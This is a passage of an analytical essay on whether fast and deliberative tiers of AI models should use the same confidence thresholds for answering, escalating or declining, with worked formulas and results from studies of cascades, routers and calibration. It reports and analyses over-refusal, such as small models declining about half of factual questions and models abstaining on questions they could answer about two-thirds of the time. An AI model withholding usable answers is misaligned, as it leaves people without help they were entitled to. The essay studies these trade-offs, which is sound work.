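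OpenAI adjusts how individual tiers hedge. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and overly declarative phrasing, according to its release notes. This is compatible with one rule if the caveats really were unnecessary, but a company that tunes each tier separately can easily end up with several rules.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" among the honesty properties. The honesty passage it quotes justifies the standard by people's need to trust what AIs tell them. That passage refers to Claude as a whole and has no separate standard for smaller models or lower effort. But calibration alone doesn't require a single abstention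 threshold, since two calibrated tiers could differ in whether they answer at 60% confidence or only at 90%.

Neither company's passages on uncertainty and honesty mention tiers. The passages fit the one-rule position better than the alternatives because they make caution depend on confidence and consequences, but they don't commit either company to a common threshold.

### Stating the penalty in the question

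*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating both the threshold t and the matching penalty of t / (1 − t) in the question itself. Writing the penalty as λ shows that this is the same threshold as before:

λ = t / (1 − t)

λ − λt = t

t = λ / (1 + λ)

Stating the confidence threshold matters because a model that isn't told the penalty for a wrong answer has to rely on a built-in level of caution, which will be too high for some uses and too low for others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that with an explicit threshold, a single model may be the best choice at every level of risk. A company could then give every tier the same threshold for a given app, such as 50% for a quiz app and 90% for an app for pharmacists, and the tiers would differ only in how often they reach it.

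Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined 1, while GPT-5-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52, according to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Without a penalty, o4-mini wins by 2 points. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-mini scores −4. The comparison without a penalty also understates how many questions GPT-5-mini can answer correctly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini once the questions stated how errors would count.

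That paper is a later version of the same work. It calls questions that state the scoring "open rubric" questions and mostly expresses the threshold as credit for declining. For example, a model might earn 0.75 points for declining instead of losing 3 points for an error. The best decision is the same under either scheme, but the paper argues that credit for declining makes the incentive easier to understand.

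Kalai and colleagues also tested whether this kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. Four models each answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether their two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. Under ordinary scoring, the method appeared to hurt performance, lowering Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty equivalent to 1 point per error, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

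The method needs two answers and a comparison, so it uses considerably more computation than a single answer. A deliberative tier could fit that within its budget more easily than a fast one, so it may be better at identifying which of its answers fall below the threshold, even under the same rule.

Stated thresholds work less well outside tests, because models follow them imperfectly and users rarely state one. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator, and a general assistant has to judge such differences for itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An arbitrary threshold is acceptable in a test as long as it is stated, but not in a medical assistant. If a fast tier tends to miss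 that a short question has high stakes, it will apply a different threshold from the slower tier, even though the company gave both the same rule.

### Unequal confidence scores

Critics can object that the same rule produces different error rates when one tier's confidence scores are less accurate. In the earlier example with 100 questions per tier, the fast tier was overconfident. Suppose the deliberative tier's scores are accurate and the company applies a 75% cutoff to both. Each tier answers 80 questions, but the fast tier gets about 17% of its answers wrong, more than twice the deliberative tier's 7.5%.

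A supporter would reply that the rule concerns the real chance of being right, so the company has to correct each tier's scores first. After that correction, the fast tier answers 50 questions and gets 9% of them wrong. A small gap in error rates remains because the rule sets a minimum chance of being right for each answer, not an average. Closing the gap would mean withholding ten answers that each have an 85% chance of being right. With λ = 3, each is worth 0.40 points, so users of the fast tier would lose 4 points.

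This reply is sound if the company can make the correction. It would have to measure confidence separately for each model and effort setting, probably for each subject too, and again whenever it changed the thinking time. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives some grounds for optimism, since it argues that good calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. But a small model with patchy medical knowledge is in the second situation. If its confidence scores are also poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones, it may have to decline nearly all dose questions.

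### When a better answer is one click away

Another objection to a uniform rule is that a fast tier's user may be able to get a better answer within a minute. With a common threshold of 75%, the fast tier would give an answer at 80% confidence, and settling for that answer seems wasteful if the deliberative tier would probably do better.

A supporter can answer that all tiers should use the same formula, even if it gives them different thresholds. The value of the better answer belongs in v. In the earlier example with λ = 3, a good fallback raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.89. That higher threshold applies only to people who can use the fallback. Someone on a free plan without access to the deliberative tier, or a subscriber who has used up the allowance, should still get the 80% answer. A deliberative tier should also raise its own threshold if it can pass the question to an on-duty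 pharmacist.

Even with a common formula, most fast tiers with a working fallback will use a higher threshold than the deliberative tier behind them, so users will see two policies. The predictability argument is also weaker, because the threshold now depends on the user's plan and remaining allowance. A single threshold for all tiers would keep that predictability, but it would sometimes give people a worse answer than they could easily have had.

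For low-stakes questions, an assistant can avoid much of this conflict by giving a hedged answer and offering to keep working. In a *Model Spec* example, the assistant gives a wrong answer to a difficult mathematics problem, names an assumption it isn't sure about and asks whether it should continue. OpenAI marks this reply as having minor issues, but marks the same error stated with confidence as a violation. The approach is riskier for the child's dose, because the parent may act on the first number before getting a better one.

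## The case for a fast tier that declines or passes on more questions

A fast tier loses little by withholding a doubtful answer if a deliberative tier can take over within half a minute. Supporters of the second position conclude that the fast tier should require more confidence before answering than a model with no fallback. In the earlier example with λ = 3, a good fallback raised the fast tier's threshold from 0.75 to 0.89. With that fallback, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.20 points, while passing the question on is worth 0.55.

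Too much caution also does less harm when another model takes over. In *SATER*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to reply "Sorry, I can't answer that" when they were likely to fail, and used that reply to trigger a larger model. They point out that a model that declines too often is much less useful on its own. In a routing system, the extra refusals only increase the compute used, because every question still gets an answer.

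Supporters of one formula for all tiers can accept this. The two sides still disagree about how good the fallback is on the questions that reach it, and whether the fast tier can identify which ones to send.

### Passing a question on and declining it

A fast tier can withhold its answer either by passing the question on or by declining for the whole system, and research papers often use one word for both. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), the system "abstains" by forwarding the question to a human expert, which is escalation. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) used the same confidence score to send doubtful questions to a larger model in one test and to reject questions with no correct answer choice in another.

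One score can serve both purposes, but it needs two thresholds. The invented figures below use λ = 3, a penalty of 0.10 for the wait, and a value of 0 for declining.

| Fast tier's chance of being right | Deliberative tier: right, wrong, declines | Value of answering now | Value of passing on | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96%, 3%, 1% | 0.80 | 0.77 | Answer |
| 80% | 85%, 4%, 11% | 0.20 | 0.63 | Pass on |
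| 50% | 55%, 10%, 35% | −1.00 | 0.15 | Pass on |
| 20% | 20%, 5%, 75% | −2.20 | −0.05 | Decline |

The fast tier declines the 20% questions only because of the wait, without which passing them on would be worth 0.05. If waiting and computation had no penalty and the deliberative tier judged its own chances correctly, passing a question on could never be worse than declining it, because the deliberative tier could still decline. So a high fallback value is a reason to pass more questions on, and the reason for the fast tier to decline for the whole system is to save time or computation. If the company also counted 0.20 points of computing costs for each question passed on, the value of passing on the 50% questions would drop to −0.05, and the fast tier should decline those too.

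### How a cascade works

A cascade tries models in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. Zellinger and colleagues studied cascades in which every model can decline to answer.

1. The small model writes an answer, and the system calculates a confidence score for it.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the user gets that answer.
3. If the score lies between the two thresholds, the large model takes over.
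4. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system declines without calling the large model.
5. The large model has nobody to pass the question to, so it has one threshold and either answers or declines.

On multiple-choice questions, the confidence score starts from the probability that the model gives its top option. On open questions, the system asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes". In both cases, a simple statistical model fitted to about 300 examples converts this number into a chance of being right. (A developer could also build different degrees of caution into the two models by training them with different penalties for errors.)

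The thresholds should minimize this loss:

loss = P(wrong answer) + λc × average cost + λa × P(abstention)

The weights λc and λa set how bad computing costs and abstentions are relative to an error, which counts as 1. They are separate from the λ used so far. If λa = 0.25, for example, an abstention is a quarter as bad as an error, so the last model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This matches the earlier case with λ = 3 and no fallback. Raising λc lowers the upper threshold, so the small model answers more questions itself. A higher λa lowers the thresholds below which the models decline.

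Zellinger and colleagues compared these cascades with ones in which only the large model could decline. They used 16 pairs of models from the Llama 3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 families and averaged the loss over a grid of weights. The table shows the effect of letting the small model decline too. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, XSum tests summarization, and the other datasets mostly test knowledge.

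| Benchmark | Loss | Errors | Cost | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −1.2% | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 points |
| MedMCQA | −1.9% | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 points |
| MMLU | −3.2% | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 points |
| TriviaQA | +2.0% | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 points |
| TruthfulQA | −1.7% | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 points |
| XSum | −7.3% | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 points |
| Average | −2.2% | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 points |

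The gain is modest, and much of it comes from XSum. Without XSum, the average loss falls by only 1.2%. The worse result on TriviaQA probably comes from imperfect tuning, because setting the lower threshold to zero makes a cascade that can decline early behave like one that can't.

Most of the benefit is lower computing costs. Across the six benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 13.7% to 13.0% of all questions while abstentions rose by 4.1 percentage points, so right answers must have fallen by about 3.4 percentage points. For users with λ = 3 and no other help, the 0.7 fewer errors per 100 questions gain 2.1 points and the 3.4 fewer right answers lose 3.4, a net loss of 1.3. These averages mix many different weights, so a cascade tuned for such users would do better. Zellinger and colleagues found that early abstention helped most when cost mattered a lot and abstentions mattered little. Those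 priorities may be closer to those of a company running a free tier than to those of its users.

Their worked example shows where the savings come from. Suppose the large model would decline 30% of all questions. The small model predicts a fifth of those abstentions, and 80% of its predictions are right. It then correctly stops 6% of all questions and wrongly stops another 1.5%, which the large model would have answered. Each stopped question costs about a tenth as much as a full run. If a full run costs C, the average cost falls to

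0.925 × C + 0.075 × C/10 = 0.9325 × C

This saves 6.75% and raises the abstention rate from 30% to 31.5%. The calculation assumes that every question would otherwise reach the large model. If the small model could answer half of them at a tenth of the cost, the average cost would start at 0.55C, and the same absolute saving would be about 12% of that.

### Cascades and routers in 2026

The models in those experiments are outdated, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones. Two cascade designs from 2026 don't let the system decline. In Bouchard (2026), *Is Escalation Worth It?*, the last model has to answer whatever reaches it. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a share of a total budget for wrong answers. A model that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong uses two points of the budget,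 although its own error rate is 20%. But if every model rejects a question, the cascade returns the most confident of the rejected answers, and errors in those answers don't count against the budget. Without a hedge, the user can't tell such an answer from one that a model accepted.

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that can decline requests. It serves AI agents that call other programs, for example to place a stock order, where one wrong number can do lasting harm. Before any language model starts, a small classifier estimates the chance that each of eight models would produce the right call, and the chance that none would. If the chance that none would is high enough, the router returns the request to the agent, which can then ask the user for clarification or call the most expensive model anyway.

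All eight models failed on 14.3% of the test requests. The router declined 9% of all requests, including 57% of those that every model failed, so roughly nine in ten of its abstentions were on such requests. It nearly always decided within 17 milliseconds. A component that needs little compute can therefore predict when all the models in a set will fail, at least on requests similar to its training data. A consumer assistant receives a much wider range of questions, and developers labelling training examples can check a stock order more easily than medical advice.

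### Recognizing its own failures

A fast tier can pass on the right questions only if its confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. If its confidence is the same for every question, it has to treat them all alike. When it is right 70% of the time, λ = 3 and v = 0.55, it should pass every question on, which only delays the deliberative tier.

The evidence on small models is mixed. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their chance of success on command-line tasks before they began. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, overestimated its chances by 38 percentage points, and GLM-5.2, a much stronger one, by 13. Requiring a small model to be more confident before it answers can correct for this if it tends to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that small models ranked their answers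 by confidence about as reliably as much larger ones.

Other tests found large differences among small models. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which covers grading student work, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.86 for Claude Haiku, 0.76 for GPT Nano and 0.68 for Gemini Lite. Gemini Lite used only three confidence values. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT-5.4 nano. Because a good result for one small model is weak evidence about another, a company has to test its own fast tier on the kinds of questions its users ask.

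A fast tier may be able to detect its errors without being able to predict which of them the deliberative tier would correct. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* with three pairs of models, each combining a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with one of 3 to 4 billion. They measured how well the smaller model's low confidence identified errors that the larger one corrected. The AUROC was 0.71 for sorting texts by topic, 0.61 for reading comprehension and 0.51 for a test of knowledge and reasoning. On that last test, two of the three pairs did no better when the larger model received the half of the questions the smaller one was least confident about than when it received a random half.

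The smaller models were often confidently wrong there, with errors in 63% to 86% of even the most confident fifth of their answers. Commercial fast tiers are far more capable, but they could have the same problem on questions near the limit of their ability. A fast tier that recognizes its errors poorly needlessly passes on questions it had right and lets through some errors that the deliberative tier could have corrected, though this doesn't change how good the deliberative tier is on any particular question.

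### When both tiers fail

A fallback is worth less if it fails on the same questions as the fast tier. Bouchard derives a formula for how much a two-model cascade gains by passing on its least confident answers instead of the same number of random ones. Averaged over all possible shares of questions passed on, the gain in accuracy is

gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the small and large models. A₁ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence score on its own answers, and A₂ measures how well the same score separates the large model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a₁ is 60%, a₂ is 80% and A₁ is 0.80. If the small model's confidence does not predict the large model's errors, A₂ is 0.50 and the average gain is 7.2 percentage points. If the two models tend to get the same questions wrong and A₂ is 0.75, the gain falls to 3.2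 points. A confidence score that mainly reflects how hard a question is for both models can therefore be good for deciding when to decline but poor for deciding when to pass a question on.

Bouchard simulated confidence scores that always had an AUROC of 0.9 for the small model's own answers. As the scores increasingly reflected shared difficulty, the gain from choosing questions by confidence fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on MMLU, and from 3.9 points to slightly below zero on a mathematics benchmark. With real confidence scores, two-model cascades were still 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model for the same budget.

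Passing on the hardest questions can help less than passing on slightly easier ones. Wang, White and colleagues (*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, 2026) ranked questions by how many of 26 models failed on them and sent one fifth of the questions to a strong model. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent the second-hardest fifth than when they sent the hardest. The weaker and stronger models both usually fail on the hardest questions, so passing those on can add little. This supports setting a limit on difficulty beyond which the fast tier stops passing questions on.

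Commercial routers don't seem to be good at identifying which questions need a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings, and none was more accurate than a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost. The strength of the model a router chose was at most weakly related to the question's difficulty. Those routers choose a model before seeing an answer, so a cascade that checks the fast tier's own answer has more information to use.

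Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore exceed about 95% accuracy on this set. Newer models may solve some of the 17, and other problems among them may have faulty answer keys. With λ = 3 and a penalty of 0.10 for waiting, passing a question to the deliberative tier is worth −0.10 if that tier declines and −3.10 if it answers wrongly, which is slightly worse than an immediate wrong answer from the fast tier.

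### Delay and unequal access

A longer wait makes the fallback less valuable. With λ = 3, if an extra delay reduces v from 0.55 to 0.15, the threshold for answering falls from 0.89 to 0.79. The fast tier should then answer a question it has an 80% chance of getting right, which it would otherwise have passed on.

Hossen and colleagues also timed their cascades. When the smaller model passed on a quarter of the questions, the whole set took 28% to 58% less time than with the larger model alone. When it passed on half, the set took only 1% to 32% less time, partly because the questions it passed on could be unusually long. These figures are averages, and a person whose question is passed on usually waits longer than if the larger model had started at once.

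A fast tier can reduce this delay by stopping early when an attempt is likely to fail. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, passing on a question from the original Llama 3.1 8B added a delay equivalent to 304 tokens, because the system first waited for several complete answers. After training, the model could decline almost immediately, and the added delay fell to 6 tokens. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a small model should hand over a question mid-answer if its running estimate of success drops too low.

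For people without access to a stronger tier, the threshold should stay at 0.75. Even when everyone has access to one, a single confidence cutoff can pass on a larger share of some groups' questions than others'. Hossen and colleagues used questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and passed on the half that the small models were least confident about. In one test, the share passed on differed by 30 percentage points between languages. English speakers would most often have had the fewest questions passed on, probably because the small models were more confident in English. Passing on the same share in every language removed the gap with little effect on overall accuracy. Davidov and colleagues similarly warn that abstention could lead to unequal service if its rate differs between groups of users.

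Models that run on a phone or laptop often have no fallback. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited Apple's on-device model in the form available to outside app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged almost 99% and was about as good as chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.47). Length, wording and other visible features of the answers gave users almost no help in spotting errors.

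Pandey and colleagues then had the model answer each question several times and made the system abstain or escalate when the answers disagreed. On questions with a false premise, confident invented answers fell from 75% to 3%. Selective accuracy rose from 43% to 83%. A fast tier can therefore choose much better which questions to decline, even with no slower tier to pass them to, but generating the extra answers uses some of the computation it was meant to save.

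### Pointing to a person or a source

More thinking can't supply a fact that the question leaves out. If the safety of taking two medicines together depends on the person's kidney function, the fast tier should ask about it or recommend a pharmacist, who can check the person's records. If the answer is printed in the package leaflet, the tier should look it up or say where to find it. The fast tier should also refer the user to a person or a source when its confidence is so low that a larger model would probably fail too. In an emergency, the assistant should give the number to call without waiting for a deliberative tier.

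The value of such advice depends on whether people follow it. Suppose a pharmacist would answer 97% of these questions correctly and 1% incorrectly, and could not settle the rest. Suppose also that going there reduces the value to the user by 0.30. With λ = 3, the fallback is worth 0.97 − 0.03 − 0.30 = 0.64, more than the deliberative tier's 0.55, and the fast tier's threshold is 0.91. If only 60% of people go and the rest give up on the question, v falls to 0.38 and the threshold to 0.85. If the other 40% guess instead and are right half the time, each guess is worth −1 on average, so v falls to about −0.02 and the threshold to just under 0.75.

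A company can prevent some of that loss by making the advice easier to follow. The fast tier could write out the exact question to ask the pharmacist, with the names and doses of both medicines. It could also tell the person not to take the medicines together until they have asked, which would protect some of the people who never ask.

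## The case for a fast tier that answers more freely

Someone who asks an assistant for a keyboard shortcut can check the answer immediately by trying it. Suppose getting and trying the fast tier's answer takes 10 seconds, while the deliberative tier takes 60 seconds and is always right. If the person turns to the deliberative tier only when the fast answer fails, the average time is 10 + (1 − p) × 60 seconds, where p is the fast tier's chance of being right. This is less than 60 seconds whenever p is above one in six. A fast tier that withheld every answer with less than a 75% chance of being right would waste this person's time.

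Supporters of the third position think fast tiers receive many questions where an error does little harm and people mainly want a quick reply. If a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a right one does good (λ = 0.25), and the person has no other way to get an answer, the threshold for answering is a 20% chance of being right (0.25 / 1.25).

People seem to prefer speed. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing questions automatically for Free and Go users and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant unless they picked a reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to reply. Before the router, reasoning models accounted for under 1% of use among free users. But the change also saved OpenAI money, and The Decoder notes that most users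 don't know there are different models, which partly explains the 1%.

A 20-word caveat takes about 5 seconds to read, which is worth about 4 cents to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. If the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the caveat would always prevent the harm, reading it is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about 42 cents. Most errors about film trivia would cost less than that. A bare "70% sure" takes a second or less to read, so this argument applies more to long caveats than to hedging in general.

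### When a late answer is worth less than a wrong one

In some tasks, a poor answer now is better than a good one later. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a two-player war game in two modes. In one, the models could think for as long as they liked before each turn. In the other, the game continued while they thought. One of the models, Qwen3-30B, comes in a version that thinks before acting and one that doesn't.

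| Qwen3-30B | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Matches won, unlimited time | 50% | 23% |
| Matches won, real time | 42% | 73% |
| Tool calls with errors | 19% | 31% |
| Actions per game | 95 | 492 |

The version without thinking made more errors but acted about five times as often, which was enough to win in real time. (The two modes had different sets of opponents, so comparisons are safer within a row than across rows.) Thinking was only one source of delay. The non-thinking version of a much larger model, Kimi-K2, won only 34% of its real-time matches, and Li and colleagues attribute part of the success of GLM-4.6, the real-time winner, to the fast computing infrastructure it ran on. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes the same trade-off in high-frequency trading and a fighting game, where a slow model may still be working on a situation that has already changed.

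A question to an assistant is rarely a race like this, and a player who makes a bad move can often make up for it with the next one. A more ordinary case is someone who has to act immediately and will guess if the assistant declines. Suppose a traveller has to choose between two trains that are about to leave, and would guess right with probability q. Declining is then worth

v = q − (1 − q)λ = (1 + λ)q − λ

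and the threshold for answering becomes

(λ + v) / (1 + λ) = q

The penalty λ has dropped out, so the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the traveller's own guess, however bad the wrong train would be. If that guess has a 50% chance of being right, an answer with a 60% chance is worth giving.

This argument holds even when the stakes are high, but only for people who would otherwise guess. If the traveller would ask a conductor instead, v and the threshold are both higher. In the earlier medicines case, the person can usually wait instead of taking the two together, so the harm of a wrong "yes" counts in full again.

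### Pricing errors, delay and abstention

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put the whole trade-off into dollars:

reward = −(computing cost + price of delay × delay + price of an error, if the answer is wrong + price of an abstention, if the model declines)

Each price is what the organization running the system would pay to avoid one error, one abstention or one second of delay. For a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, the suggested prices are more than $100 per error and perhaps $1 per minute of delay. For a shopping site's search engine, an error might cost $1, but every tenth of a second matters because slow pages drive customers away.

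Once the model has an answer, only the last two prices matter, and it should give that answer when

p > 1 − (price of an abstention / price of an error)

This is Chow's rule, with the rejection penalty c equal to the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. If an abstention costs 10 cents in annoyance and an error costs 20 cents, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If the error costs $333 instead, the threshold is 99.97%. If an error costs less than an abstention, the model should always answer.

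Zellinger and Thomson tested which model a company should use, in experiments that did not include abstention. They gave 500 of the most difficult questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, to three reasoning models and three non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to 10 times as long. In a second test, they compared one large reasoning model with cascades that tried a smaller model first. The table gives the price of an error above which the slower option was better.

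| Price of delay | Reasoning model beats non-reasoning model | Large model alone beats cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.01 or $0.20 | $0.10 |
| $0.50 a minute | not stated separately | $10 |
| $10 a minute | $10 or $100 | $1,000 |

Two cells have two figures because the paper's introduction gives $0.01 and $10, while its results section gives $0.20 (comparing the average of each group) and $100. The cascade column also has an exception when Llama 3.1 405B is the smaller model. That cascade beat the large model alone in most scenarios, at error prices up to $10,000, because Llama was unusually good at judging its own answers. Llama also graded all the answers, which may have biased the results in its favor, although it had the correct answers to compare with when grading.

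A simple calculation shows why delay has such a large effect. The slower model is worth using when

price of an error × reduction in error rate > extra computing cost + price of delay × extra delay

Suppose the slower model costs 2 cents more and takes a minute longer. On hard questions it lowers the error rate from 30% to 10%, and on easy ones from 4% to 3%.

| Price of delay | Break-even price of an error, hard questions | Break-even price of an error, easy questions |
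|---|---|---|
| Free | $0.10 | $2 |
| $0.50 a minute | $2.60 | $52 |
| $10 a minute | $50.10 | $1,002 |

Computing costs hardly matter once the user's time is given a monetary value. A slower model is worth the wait only if it prevents errors, and it can't prevent many on questions that the fast tier nearly always gets right. Results from the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark therefore make slow models look more valuable than they are for the typical question to a consumer assistant.

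These figures support fast answers to trivial questions. If an error costs 20 cents and a minute of waiting costs 50 cents, the user loses more by waiting a minute for each answer than by being wrong every time.

For serious questions, the same framework points the other way. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. An average payout is about $500,000, and about two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. A doctor faces a claim roughly once in 13.5 years, or once in 100,000 diagnoses, and they assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then

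(2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,500

and the price of an error is $500,000 / 1,500, or about $333.

When each error cost $333, the reasoning models were the better choice at every price of delay tested. A fast tier is already the worse choice for such questions, and answering them more freely would make it slightly worse.

The $333 is also probably far too low from the patient's point of view. It covers only what the doctor or insurer pays out, and by this calculation they pay nothing for 1,499 of every 1,500 errors. If the average error does the patient $5,000 of harm, the price should be about 15 times higher. The method would also lower the price of each error to $67 if doctors made five times as many errors and faced the same number of lawsuits. A company that set its fast tier's threshold by its own legal risk would let the tier answer much more freely than users should want.

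### The price of declining too often

Some fast models often decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on people, places, works and other items drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question asked for a short overview and three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. GPT-5-mini declined 50% of the questions, the small open model GPT-oss-20b declined 56%, and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49%. The full-sized GPT-5 declined 10%. Many of the items were obscure, so the models would probably decline a smaller share of everyday questions.

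Robertson and colleagues warn that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, but their results show that a model may gain little by answering. The table converts their published rates into counts out of 300 facts, three for each of 100 questions. A response about the wrong thing altogether counts as three wrong facts.

| Model | Questions declined | Right facts | Wrong facts | Facts withheld |
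|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 100 | 51 | 149 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.4% | 146 | 153 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 55 | 151 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 56 | 236 | 8 |

GPT-4.1-mini, which hardly ever declined to answer, gave 46 more right facts than GPT-5-mini and 102 more wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong fact does less than 45% as much harm as a right one does good. Gemma gave 85 more wrong facts than Llama and only one more right one. The models in each pair differ in more than caution, so the table can't show what would happen if OpenAI made GPT-5-mini answer more. But it suggests that a fast tier should answer obscure questions freely only when errors are nearly harmless.

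*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models withhold usable answers. When models that had chosen "Unknown" on two-choice questions had to answer again without that option, they got about 66% right. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always described the question as unanswerable. With v = 0, an answer that is 66% likely to be right is worth giving if an error is less than about twice as bad as a right answer is good. A quiz player would therefore have been better off with the answers, but abstaining would have been correct for a patient, who could be harmed far more by an error.

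Supporters of the third position also worry that people will give up on an assistant that keeps declining. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) reports experiments in which participants' own waiting time was at stake. They could wait for a human agent who always solved the problem, or immediately start with a chatbot that sometimes failed, in which case they had to wait for the agent anyway. People used the chatbot less as its failure rate rose, and less than they would have if they had minimized their expected wait. They avoided the two-stage process even when the labels didn't reveal which option was the bot. A fast tier that often passes questions on could put people off in the same way.

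But when waits were short, fewer people in the experiment chose a chatbot that always offered a solution, right or wrong, than chose one that admitted when it couldn't handle a request. Kagan and colleagues recommend being open about what a chatbot can't do and giving people faster access to an agent when it fails. The finding is awkward for the third position, since a fast tier that answers almost everything without hedging is much like the chatbot that always offered a solution.

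In a Gartner survey (2026) of 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. Wrong answers and abstentions can both be negative experiences, so the figure gives a company reason to avoid both and doesn't settle whether a fast tier should answer more freely.

OpenAI loosened its most-used model after complaints that it sometimes refused questions it could safely answer, or sounded preachy (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). In the announcement's example, the older model spends several paragraphs on what it won't do before it helps with the physics of a long archery shot. The complaints were mostly about safety refusals and tone, so they are weak evidence about how users react to "I don't know". On questions in fields such as medicine and law, the new model also hallucinated less, by about 27% with web search and 20% without it. A company can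 therefore remove unnecessary caveats and reduce errors in the same update, but OpenAI did not say whether the new model declined more or fewer questions out of uncertainty.

A useful partial answer may frustrate people less than abstaining does. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial compliance. The study looked at safety refusals, where people may suspect the assistant of judging them, so they might react differently to an honest "I'm not sure."

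### When trivial and serious questions arrive together

The third position depends on people bringing only low-stakes questions to the fast tier. But many people use whichever model the app gives them, so a single low threshold for answering would apply to questions about drug doses as well as keyboard shortcuts.

A small share of serious questions is enough to change the best threshold. Suppose 95% of the questions have λ = 0.25 and 5% have λ = 99, and the model can't tell which are which. If it is equally likely to be right on both kinds and v = 0, the best single threshold depends on the average penalty:

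average λ = 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.19

threshold = 5.19 / 6.19 = 84%

If the fast tier received only trivial questions, the threshold would be 20%. If users sorted their questions quite well, taking nine tenths of the serious ones elsewhere and leaving about 0.5%, the threshold would still be roughly 43%, more than twice as high.

A supporter of a freer fast tier can reply that the model should set a different threshold for each question, answering the shortcut question at 20% confidence and the dose question only at 99%. That is a good policy, but it has little to do with tiers, because a deliberative tier should also answer the shortcut question at 20%. The reply therefore supports setting the threshold by question, which supporters of a single rule already accept.

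The tier could still matter when the question doesn't reveal the stakes. "Is this mushroom edible?" could come from someone doing a crossword or someone foraging. If people mostly used fast tiers for idle questions, choosing one would be some evidence that the stakes are low. A tier the user got by default provides almost no such evidence. Pressing ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which cuts the thinking short, provides a little more, but it is better evidence of impatience than of low stakes, since someone whose child has just swallowed a piece of the mushroom would press it too.

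## Whether longer thinking improves a model's judgement of when to answer

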